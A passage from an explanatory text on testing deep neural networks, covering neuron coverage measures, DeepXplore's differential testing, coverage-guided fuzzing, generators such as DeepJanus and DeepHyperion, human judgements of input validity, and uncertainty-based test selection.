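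NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|,

where *N* is the set of all neurons and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. (The formula as printed in 2017 has "for all" inputs, but the accompanying text makes clear that one is enough.)

Suppose a toy network should steer towards the brighter side of a picture. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the brightness *a* of the left half and the brightness *b* of the right half. It has five neurons, three hidden ones and two that give the output, and the tester runs two pictures:

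| Neuron | Picture 1: *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 | Picture 2: *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) | 0.7 | 0 |
| *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*) | 0 | 0.6 |
| *h*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| left = max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₃) | 0.7 | 0 |
| right = max(0, *h*₂ − *h*₃) | 0 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the first picture activates two of the five neurons, so coverage is 40%. The second activates the other three, which brings coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, only *h*₁, *h*₂ and "left" count as active, and the same two pictures cover 60%.

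The network steers correctly on both pictures, so the tester has full coverage and no failures. But on a bright picture with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.7, *h*₁ is 0.2 and *h*₃ is 0.6, so both outputs are zero and the car goes straight on. In this failure *h*₁ and *h*₃ are active together, while the tests activated them only separately. Covering pairs of neurons would require a test with both active, but that test might not expose the failure, because a picture with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.1 also activates both and the network correctly steers left. There are also many pairs to cover. Two of the steering networks have 1,560 neurons each, which gives each network 1.2 million pairs.

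### Searching for inputs on which networks disagree

DeepXplore generates new test pictures that nobody has labelled, so it needs an oracle that works without labels. It uses *differential testing*, which means running several systems built for the same task on the same input. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Programmers had long tested compilers this way.

The search works as follows:

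1. Take an unlabelled picture, the seed, on which all the networks give the same answer, *c*.
2. Pick one network *j* at random. The aim is to make this network change its answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Pick a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated.
4. Calculate the score Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*), where the sum runs over all networks except *j*. Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence in the answer *c*, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of neuron *n*. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.
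5. Calculate the *gradient*, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each pixel, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score. This is called *gradient ascent*. Training a network uses a similar calculation, but it adjusts the network's weights and leaves the input alone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the networks disagree. Then add the picture to the test set and move on to the next seed, until coverage reaches the target.

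Without restrictions, the search could produce pictures that no camera would take, so the researchers allowed it only to lighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. Whether an altered picture is still a valid input is a separate question. The published score is for classifiers. A steering network outputs an angle, so the tester must also decide how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement.

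Differential testing cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Their own three steering networks were less independent, because all were versions of one Nvidia design and were trained on the same 101,396 pictures. If those pictures had included no snow, all three networks might have failed in snow in the same way.

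### Results from 2017

Starting from 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three steering networks. In one case, a network steered left round a bend but steered right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. For three well-known classifiers of photographs, nearly every seed led to a disagreement, and for three detectors of malicious PDF files, between 789 and 1,253 did. On average, an ordinary laptop took no more than a second to find each one. The results were striking at the time because the networks had scored well on conventional test sets. However, the figures measure how well the search works, and a driver would meet such failures much less often.

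It is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. The researchers ran the search three times on handwritten digits, with and without the term that activates unused neurons:

| Run | Disagreements, without and with the term | Neuron coverage, without and with | Distance from the seed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871, 776 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 237.9, 283.3 |
| 2 | 789, 680 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 194.6, 253.2 |
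| 3 | 734, 658 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 170.8, 182.7 |

With the term, the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the disagreements it did find were more diverse, and a tester can always inflate the count with near-copies of one failure. But they measure diversity by the distance in the last column, which is the total change in pixel values between a generated picture and its own seed. The search could only lighten or darken the picture in this experiment, so a higher value mostly means a stronger change in brightness and does not show that the failures had different causes.

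Another of their experiments is better evidence that active neurons reflect something meaningful. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

Neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy as a stopping rule, though. Starting from 12 seeds, DeepXplore took 10 to 12 seconds to cover every neuron it counted in a steering network. The researchers excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

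### Finer measures

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of measures that are harder to satisfy. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives their definitions. All of the following start from the lowest and highest outputs of each neuron on the training data:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides the range between them into *k* sections and counts the share of all sections that the tests reach.
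- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training output and another above its highest.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper regions.

A test reaches at most one section per neuron, so complete *k*-multisection coverage takes at least *k* tests. If every neuron in the toy network has a range from 0 to 1 and *k* is 10, the two pictures reach 10 of the 50 sections, so their coverage is 20%, compared with 100% by the simple count.

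Boundary coverage resembles boundary-value analysis, but the reasoning for it is weaker. Boundary-value analysis tests the parcel tariff around 2 kg because the tariff changes there. The edge of a neuron's training range is only the most extreme value the neuron produced on the training data. An output beyond it suggests an unusual input, but the network's answer need not change at that point.

Other researchers have proposed many more measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six of them. More measures don't help a tester who has no evidence that any of them correlates with finding failures.

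### Whether higher coverage goes with more failures

If coverage is a good guide, a test set with higher coverage should usually contain more failures than another of the same size. Many early studies checked this with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Adding them to a test set tends to raise its coverage.

Zenan Li and colleagues argued in 2019, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, that evidence of this kind proves little. They found adversarial examples throughout the fine divisions that coverage measures create, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find failures almost anywhere, whether or not it tries to raise coverage. In test sets of natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs.

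In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) raised coverage by adding to existing attack algorithms a term that rewards activating more neurons. Test sets with higher coverage contained fewer failures, their images looked less natural, and the network's answers were spread less evenly over the classes. This agrees with the table for DeepXplore, where the coverage term also reduced the number of disagreements. A search that must both activate new neurons and cause failures has to compromise between the two.

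*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) challenged a related hope, that coverage would indicate *robustness*, a network's ability to give the right answer on altered inputs.

### Counting faults instead of failures

These comparisons are mostly based on failure counts, which can also mislead. If a digit recogniser cannot read crossbarred sevens, a test set with 50 of them produces 50 failures, perhaps all from one fault. A set that produces ten failures of six different kinds would be more useful to developers. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimated the number of faults and compared coverage with that estimate.

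The researchers described each misclassified image by its visual features and by how the network got it wrong. For instance, crossbarred sevens that the recogniser reads as fours would be similar in both respects. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar failures, and counted each cluster as one fault.

Clustering similar failures assumes that they have the same cause, so a cluster is only a guess about which failures a single repair would fix. A developer could check the guess by retraining the network on some of the inputs in a cluster and seeing whether it stops failing on the others.

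As an alternative to coverage, Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined measures of how much the inputs in a test set differ from one another. The most successful was *geometric diversity*. It starts by running every image through VGG-16, a standard network trained on photographs, and recording the values in one of its later layers. These values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are the image's features. The geometric diversity of a set *S* is

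*G*(*S*) = det(*VV*ᵀ),

where the matrix *V* has one row per image and one column per feature. This determinant is the square of the volume that the images' feature vectors span. With two images and two features, the volume is the area of a parallelogram:

- The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so the diversity is 1.
- The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly parallel and span an area of only 0.1, so the diversity is 0.01.
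- Two identical vectors span no area, so the diversity is 0.

A single pair of duplicates makes the diversity of the whole set zero, so the tester must remove duplicates first. The set also cannot contain more images than there are features. The tester can calculate the measure without access to the network under test.

In experiments with four image datasets and five networks, geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults. Coverage did not correlate with faults or diversity in sets of natural images, and it took longer to compute.

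This is strong evidence against coverage, but the evidence for geometric diversity is weaker. Both the diversity score and the clusters depend on image features, so a set whose images are spread widely over those features tends to reach more clusters, even if the clusters do not correspond to separate causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also studied only the correlation, not how well geometric diversity works for selecting tests from an unlabelled pool.

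### A measure without thresholds

Some defenders of coverage think that the early measures failed because they were crude. A neuron's output varies continuously, and neurons in the same layer work together, but the simple count reduces each neuron to "active" or "inactive". In 2023 Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread over the test set. For a layer with *m* neurons,

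NLC = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|,

where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons *i* and *j*, which measures how far they vary together. When *i* and *j* are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than the earlier measures.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC is not a coverage measure, because its value can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 on a neuron, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did.

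Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of ±10 come first, the tester discards the other two tests and the value stays at 100. If the outputs of ±5 come first, the tester keeps all four and the value is 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to work out what share of the work is done, and a single layer with large outputs can dominate the total.

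They also criticise the experiments that favoured NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than the same number of noisy copies of 100 images, and that a good measure must rank the real images higher. Kim and colleagues reply that copies that look alike to people can still be different for a network.

More generally, they argue that nobody should expect coverage to correlate with a test set's ability to reveal failures. A test set of only edge cases may reveal many failures and still leave ordinary use untested. This is a fair reply to critics who treat the lack of correlation as a refutation. But it leaves coverage without a clear purpose, because a tester can check ordinary use more directly with a representative sample.

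### Coverage as a guide to generating tests

Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still help to generate tests. One way to generate tests is *fuzzing*, which means making many random changes to existing inputs and watching for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer also keeps any altered input that raises coverage and changes it further. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this technique, already used on ordinary software, to neural networks. Coverage is useful in fuzzing if it helps to find failures sooner, even if it is a poor measure of the finished test set.

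Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on such methods. They say the methods are based on the belief that more coverage makes errors more likely to appear, and they list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

In the most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven measures, including *k*-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and NLC, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. If coverage responds to failures, the second group should raise it much more.

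Adding the failures raised coverage hardly any more than adding harmless texts did. In models of Llama 2's type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the failures and 21.6 with the harmless texts. The paper gives the average difference over all measures and model types as about 0.3 points, although averaging its table of results gives 0.23. Nearly all the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not the model failed on them.

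Coverage did respond to simple kinds of variety. In 30 of 33 comparisons, it ranked test sets as expected, with texts from two classes instead of one scoring highest. A tester with labelled texts can check class balance by counting the labels. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage was also higher for a varied set than for sets made by altering a small sample of texts, although this relies on the kind of ranking that Kim and colleagues dispute.

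Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide fuzzing. They generated 10,000 altered texts with each method and counted those that changed a classifier's answer:

| Guide | Failures in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

The original measure from 2017 found only 15 more failures than random changes did, which could easily be due to chance. The three measures together found 456 more, an increase of 29% and the best result for coverage on language models so far. However, the comparison gives each method the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. The paper reports that the combined method took about 265 seconds but gives no time for random changes. At the random method's rate, finding another 456 failures would take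 about 2,900 more texts, and a small classifier can process that many short texts in well under 265 seconds. Random changes might therefore find as many failures in the same time.

Neuron activity may also help detect *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that this activity differs between normal requests and jailbreaks, and a detector based on the difference classified requests with 93.61% accuracy. Like every measure of coverage, the detector requires access to the model's neurons, which companies that sell language models over the internet do not normally give to outside testers.

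## Digit recognisers: altered inputs and whether they are still valid

Altering an existing input is an easy way to get a new test if a metamorphic relation gives the right answer. For example, a 5 with slight noise added should still be read as a 5. But a large enough alteration can turn the 5 into a 6 or a scribble. If the recogniser then outputs "6", the test will record a failure even though the recogniser may be right.

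An altered image is a useful test only if it is a *valid input*, which here means that people recognise it as a digit, and if they still read it as the original digit, so that it keeps its label. Much of the research uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Good recognisers get more than 99% of its test images right, so testers have to look beyond those images to find many failures.

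### Three ways to alter a handwritten 5

Suppose a tester starts with an image of a 5 that the recogniser reads correctly. The simplest alteration changes the brightness of individual pixels. DeepXplore lightens the image or adds patches, and DLFuzz, a tool from 2018, adds faint noise calculated to push the network towards a mistake. The tester assumes that an image whose pixels have hardly changed still shows a 5. This assumption is usually safe for faint noise, but the new image barely differs from the original, and pens and scanners rarely produce such noise.

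The tester can instead alter the strokes. A tracing program describes the digit as a set of Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. Moving a control point bends part of the digit, and another program turns the curves back into pixels. The result still looks handwritten. The tester assumes that a small movement doesn't change which digit it is, but closing the gap at the lower left of a 5 turns it into a 6. The method also requires describing the input as strokes, which is practical for digits but not for most photographs.

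A *generative model*, a network that learns to produce images resembling its training data, offers a third way. It builds each image from a list of numbers called a *latent vector*, and the set of all possible vectors is the *latent space*. Small changes to a vector can alter the slant, thickness or style of the whole digit. The tester assumes that nearby vectors produce the same digit, although the latent space has no marked border between the fives and the sixes. Some generative models take the desired digit as an extra input, and the tester then assumes that the image shows that digit.

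### Searching for pairs on either side of a boundary

A tester can find where a digit recogniser changes its answer, since handwriting has no equivalent of the parcel tariff to supply boundary values. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar images, one that the recogniser reads correctly and one that it misreads. They call these pairs the *frontier of behaviours*.

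DeepJanus combines two scores in its search. The first measures how close a pair of images is to the frontier. Each image has a margin, which is the recogniser's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, so it is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The score is the product of the two margins, or −1 if one image passes and the other fails, and lower is better. For example, margins of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and 0.9 and −0.1 give −1. The score therefore guides the search towards the frontier before any failure has been found. The second score rewards pairs whose two images are alike and that differ from the pairs already found.

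For handwritten digits, the search works as follows:

1. Take 100 images of the same digit that the recogniser reads correctly. Make two copies of each and move a control point in one of them.
2. Score every pair, and favour those that no other pair beats on both scores.
3. Alter the strokes of one image in each chosen pair to produce new pairs.
4. Save pairs on the frontier in an archive. If a new pair is very close to a saved one, keep only the pair whose two images are more alike.
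5. Replace some of the worst pairs with new ones made from the starting images, preferably images that have not yet led to a saved pair.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for 4,000 rounds in the experiment.

Even a perfect recogniser must switch from "5" to "6" somewhere, so a pair on the frontier does not prove a failure. Someone still has to look at the misread image and decide whether it is a 5. In the parcel program, the tariff sets the boundary and the tester checks the program's answers, whereas DeepJanus locates the boundary from the recogniser's answers and people check whether it is in the right place.

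Riccio and Tonella compared two recognisers, one with 99.11% accuracy on the MNIST test set and one with 84.34%. They showed people 90 misread images from each recogniser's frontier, with one person judging each image. People read 69 of the better recogniser's images as the original digit, and 82 of the weaker one's. Their average confidence in these correct readings, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.46 for the better recogniser's images and 1.52 for the weaker one's.

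The better recogniser therefore tends to fail on harder images. But people could read 77% of them, so a recogniser with 99% accuracy can fail on many images just outside its test set. The study counted an image as valid only if the person named the original digit, so a clear 6 that started as a 5 counted as invalid.

Validity is easier to judge when there is a written standard. Riccio and Tonella also used DeepJanus to bend simulated roads until a self-driving car left its lane, then checked the roads against American design guidelines, which recommend a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the better of the two driving systems failed met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the weaker one.

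### Mapping the worst input of each kind

DeepJanus produces image pairs, but developers must work out for themselves what the failures have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by arranging the images on a map. One axis might be boldness and the other slant. Each cell contains the image with that boldness and slant that the recogniser misclassifies most badly or, if it misclassifies none, the one it comes closest to misclassifying.

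Three of the researchers chose the features by looking at MNIST images. They rated 630 images for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and slant, then looked for calculations that matched their ratings. They measured boldness by the number of light pixels (a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings), discontinuity by the distance between the digit's separate parts (0.90), and slant by the slope of a line fitted through the digit (0.43). They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and no calculation matched their ratings.

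The search then fills the map:

1. Draw 900 fives from the test set and choose 800 that are spread widely over the features. Place each in its cell, keeping the one with the lowest margin if several share a cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly alter the strokes of its image.
3. Measure the new image's features and the recogniser's margin on it.
4. Put the image in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the new image has a lower margin than the current one.
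5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, which was after an hour in this experiment.

Picking cells at random stops the search from spending all its time on the kind of image that most easily makes the recogniser fail. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune.

For each of the three pairs of features, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells of a map with up to 25 cells along each side. With slant and boldness as the axes, it found 7,292 failures per run on average, while DLFuzz found 111 in the same time and DeepJanus found 43. These totals are hard to compare, because DeepJanus is designed to keep only pairs of inputs that differ from one another. Counting cells with failures is fairer, though it still favours DeepHyperion, which was designed to fill cells. By that measure, DeepHyperion led by more than 250 cells on the slant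 and boldness map.

The map can also suggest which conditions cause failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated images that failed in each cell. They highlighted cells where this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. At 95% confidence, a cell where every image fails needs at least eight images to meet both conditions. The highlighted cells included thin fives that lean to the left. Testers looking for groups of similar failures can start from properties that people have named, whereas Domino has to find a description for each group afterwards.

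As with STELLAR, these failure rates come from a search for failures and do not apply to real use. Zohdinasab and colleagues also did not ask people whether the images were still fives. Each alteration is small, but they add up over many rounds, and the search favours any change that makes the recogniser less confident in "5". Some bold fives in which part of the figure forms a circle may have become a 6 or a 9. The researchers note that the recogniser struggles with these because they can pass for either digit.

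### What people see in the altered images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated images are invalid. They ran five generators on recognisers for handwritten digits and for house numbers photographed in the street. For each task, each generator produced 100 images that started as a 5 but that the recogniser no longer read as one. Two people looked at each image and chose a digit or "not a digit". In total, 220 people took part, including those in a smaller test on photographs of pizza.

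| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits: valid | Of these, label kept | House numbers: valid | Of these, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | Strokes | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

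The percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity. These made up at most 7% of the handwritten digits but 24% to 32% of the house numbers.

On handwritten digits, nearly all the images from the two generative methods were recognisable digits, but more than 40% were no longer 5s. A tester who trusted the original label would have reported all of those as failures. House numbers were much worse: Sinvad's images looked convincing, but only 9% kept their label. DeepJanus did equally badly there because its stroke model reduces a colour photograph to a black-and-white shape. It had done well on handwriting, where strokes describe nearly everything in the image.

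DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprising because its changes are barely visible. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people might have misread many of the originals too. The study has no results for unaltered house numbers, so it is impossible to tell how often the generators changed the correct label and how often the original was already hard to read. A 5 is also close in shape to a 6, so the figures might differ for other digits.

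Pixel changes are the least likely to change an image's correct label, but they also add the least variety. Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security, where an attacker may hide changes in an image, than to ordinary use. They suggest combining the methods by creating new images with a generative model, checking that these are valid, and then making slight pixel changes to find failures. Checking the new images' labels at the same stage would also prevent most of the false alarms.

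### Filters that reject unfamiliar images

Automatic generation loses much of its advantage when two people have to check every image. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) proposed an automatic filter that uses a *variational autoencoder*, a generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them. When trained on the same images as the recogniser, the autoencoder rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

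The filter rejects an image if the autoencoder's estimated probability of rebuilding it falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester runs the autoencoder on ordinary digits and on unrelated images, such as small pictures of clothing, and finds the value that best separates the two. Dola and colleagues also built this estimate into the search, so that gradient ascent looks for images that are both useful as tests and likely under the training data.

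On average, the filter classed 42% of the tests from three existing generators as invalid. Such tests can inflate neuron coverage. In a network with 52 neurons, 100 DeepXplore images that passed the filter activated 36 neurons, and adding 100 that failed it raised the total to 42.

However, the filter measures whether an image resembles the training data, which is not the same as whether people can read it. Riccio and Tonella compared its decisions with people's, along with those of SelfOracle, a similar filter that sets its threshold from the training images alone. They report that the filters agreed with people 78% of the time. The published counts, added up over the five generators, give a less favourable picture:

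| | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images that Dola and colleagues' filter rejected | 138 of 459 | 78 of 296 |
| Invalid images that it rejected | 0 of 19 | 40 of 70 |
| Valid images that SelfOracle rejected | 60 of 459 | 47 of 296 |
| Invalid images that it rejected | 0 of 19 | 29 of 70 |

On handwritten digits, both filters accepted every invalid image and rejected many valid ones. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unfamiliar without making it harder to read. DeepXplore also turned some digits into almost uniformly white or black images that nobody could read. The filters may have accepted these because a plain image is easy to rebuild. SelfOracle's result on house numbers looks better only because it rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 black-and-white images, whether or not people could read them. Both filters accepted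 every pizza photograph, and their accuracy still averaged 87% because most of the images were valid.

These counts cast doubt on the 42% figure. Among the handwritten digits from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, two of the three generators that Dola and colleagues had examined, the filter rejected 124 images that both people judged valid and none that they judged invalid. So the 42% is probably better read as the share of tests that were unfamiliar than as the share that were invalid.

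Rejecting unfamiliar images does the most damage when the tester is looking for edge cases. Suppose the sorting office's recogniser misreads crossbarred sevens because its training set contains hardly any. An autoencoder trained on the same set will probably rebuild them badly for the same reason, so the filter may discard the images that would expose the fault. Dola and colleagues exclude such images because nobody can guarantee a network's accuracy outside its training distribution. Excluding them works if the training data cover the whole operating domain, but often the tester is trying to find out whether they do. It would be safer to use the filter to sort the images and have people check a sample of the rejected ones.

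Later filters use more than one criterion. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a framework that checks an image's features with a generative model and its pixels with measures of perceived quality. Such testing can find more meaningful faults, but it cannot guarantee that a network is safe. A plausible image may also no longer match its original label, and neither check is designed to detect this.

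### Diffusion models as test generators

Newer generative models produce much more convincing pictures. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a written description. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with variational autoencoders and *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones.

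They used the same search for all three. It starts with the latent vector of an image that the classifier gets right and makes 25 variations. In each round it keeps the 10 that are closest to being misclassified, then combines and alters them to replace the rest. It takes larger steps when progress stalls and stops at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds. Two people judged each resulting image, and 364 people took part in all. For the larger of two starting step sizes, the table shows how many of the reported failures the judges confirmed as valid images with their original label.

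| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Photographs of teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Photographs of pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most confirmed failures on photographs and the fewest on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it had trouble with handwriting because it was originally trained on colour images. It also took nearly a second to make each digit, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for the autoencoder. At 25 images per round, generating the images for an average search for a misread digit would take about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and less than half a second with the autoencoder.

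Even on photographs, people confirmed only 43% to 86% of the diffusion model's reported failures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and newer models follow written descriptions more closely, so their images may match the intended labels more often. Testers would still need to check a sample for each new generator and task, since people confirmed 4% of the same model's reported failures on house numbers but 86% on pizza.

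The search may also throw away real failures, because it discards any starting image that the classifier misreads. It discarded 13 of the diffusion model's 100 digits for this reason. Some of these may have been valid digits that the classifier got wrong without any alteration. A person could check all 13 in about a minute.

### Fixed corruptions and weather effects

Some methods apply a fixed set of alterations to images instead of searching for failures. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies the same 15 corruptions to every photograph in a standard test set. They include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and image compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of each photograph. Because every classifier is tested on the same images, researchers can compare error rates and see how quickly each classifier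 gets worse as the corruptions become more severe. A search like DeepHyperion's cannot provide this comparison, because it generates different images for each system. However, a fixed set cannot reveal weaknesses outside its 15 corruptions, and developers may train their systems specifically for those.

Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied similar effects to driving in 2018 with DeepTest. It adds rain, fog or blur to pictures from a car's camera, changes their brightness, or shifts and rotates them. Dola and colleagues describe its search as greedy and driven by neuron coverage. Its oracle is a metamorphic relation requiring the steering angle to stay the same after the change, within a tolerance the tester sets.

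The assumption that the correct steering angle stays the same is more convincing for some image changes than for others. A little fog does not move the road, so the correct angle does not change. If the whole picture shifts sideways, however, the car appears to be in a different position in its lane, and a good driver might steer differently. This is the same problem as the 5 that becomes a 6, but it is harder to notice with steering because people can't judge the correct angle from an image as easily as they can recognise a digit.

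### Whether synthetic failures predict natural ones

A classifier's failure in artificial fog may not show whether it will also fail in real fog. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues published the largest comparison of synthetic and natural changes to photographs, testing 204 classifiers. The synthetic changes included the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the natural ones included new photographs from other sources. After they allowed for each classifier's ordinary accuracy, robustness to synthetic changes was little or no guide to robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections improved robustness to natural changes in several cases, but accuracy under those changes still fell well short of ordinary accuracy.

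The results from Taori and colleagues are strong evidence against using a corruption score in place of tests on natural images. They are weaker evidence about individual failures, because the study compared overall accuracy across classifiers and did not check whether a particular synthetic failure had a natural counterpart. The classifiers are also several years old, and the relation between synthetic and natural results may differ for current models trained on much broader data.

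If DeepHyperion's map suggests that a recogniser misreads thin, left-leaning fives, a tester can calculate boldness and slant for real scanned digits, pick out those that fall in the same cells of the map and have a clerk label them. The failure rate on those digits shows whether the weakness exists outside the generator, and their share of all scanned digits shows how often it matters in use.

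## Unlabelled test pools: choosing which inputs to label

The sorting office can collect 10,000 scanned digits with almost no effort, and most will be valid inputs because customers wrote them. Most of the effort goes into the oracle, which supplies the correct labels. A clerk can label 200 digits in a few minutes, but labelling the same number of chest X-rays requires a radiologist, and labelling suspicious pieces of code requires a security analyst. Testers can therefore often label only a few hundred inputs from a pool of thousands.

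*Test selection* methods choose which inputs to label without knowing any labels. They use the inputs themselves, the network's outputs and sometimes the values of its neurons. The tester may want to find failures, estimate the network's accuracy on the whole pool or collect examples for retraining. A method that does well on one of these aims can do very badly on another.

### Selecting by uncertainty

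A classifier normally outputs a probability for each possible answer. *DeepGini*, which Yang Feng and colleagues published in 2020, picks the inputs whose probabilities are spread most evenly over several answers. Its score is

DeepGini(*x*) = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.04. The score equals the chance that two answers drawn at random from these probabilities would differ. The tester scores all 10,000 scans, sorts them and has the top 200 labelled.

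Three other scores use the same probabilities. *Confidence* is the highest probability, *margin* is the gap between the two highest, and *entropy* is −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ. With only two possible answers, all four scores rank the inputs in the same order, so a tester gets the same top 200 inputs with any of them.

Selecting inputs by uncertainty can waste labels on near-duplicates. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) explain in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* that this method favours inputs near the boundary between two answers, many of which resemble one another. For example, the 200 most uncertain scans might include 80 sloppy digits that could be a 4 or a 9, and any errors the model makes on them may all come from one fault.

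### Selecting by surprise

*Surprise adequacy*, which Jinhan Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. It compares the values of the neurons in a chosen layer with the values that the training examples produced there. There are three common versions:

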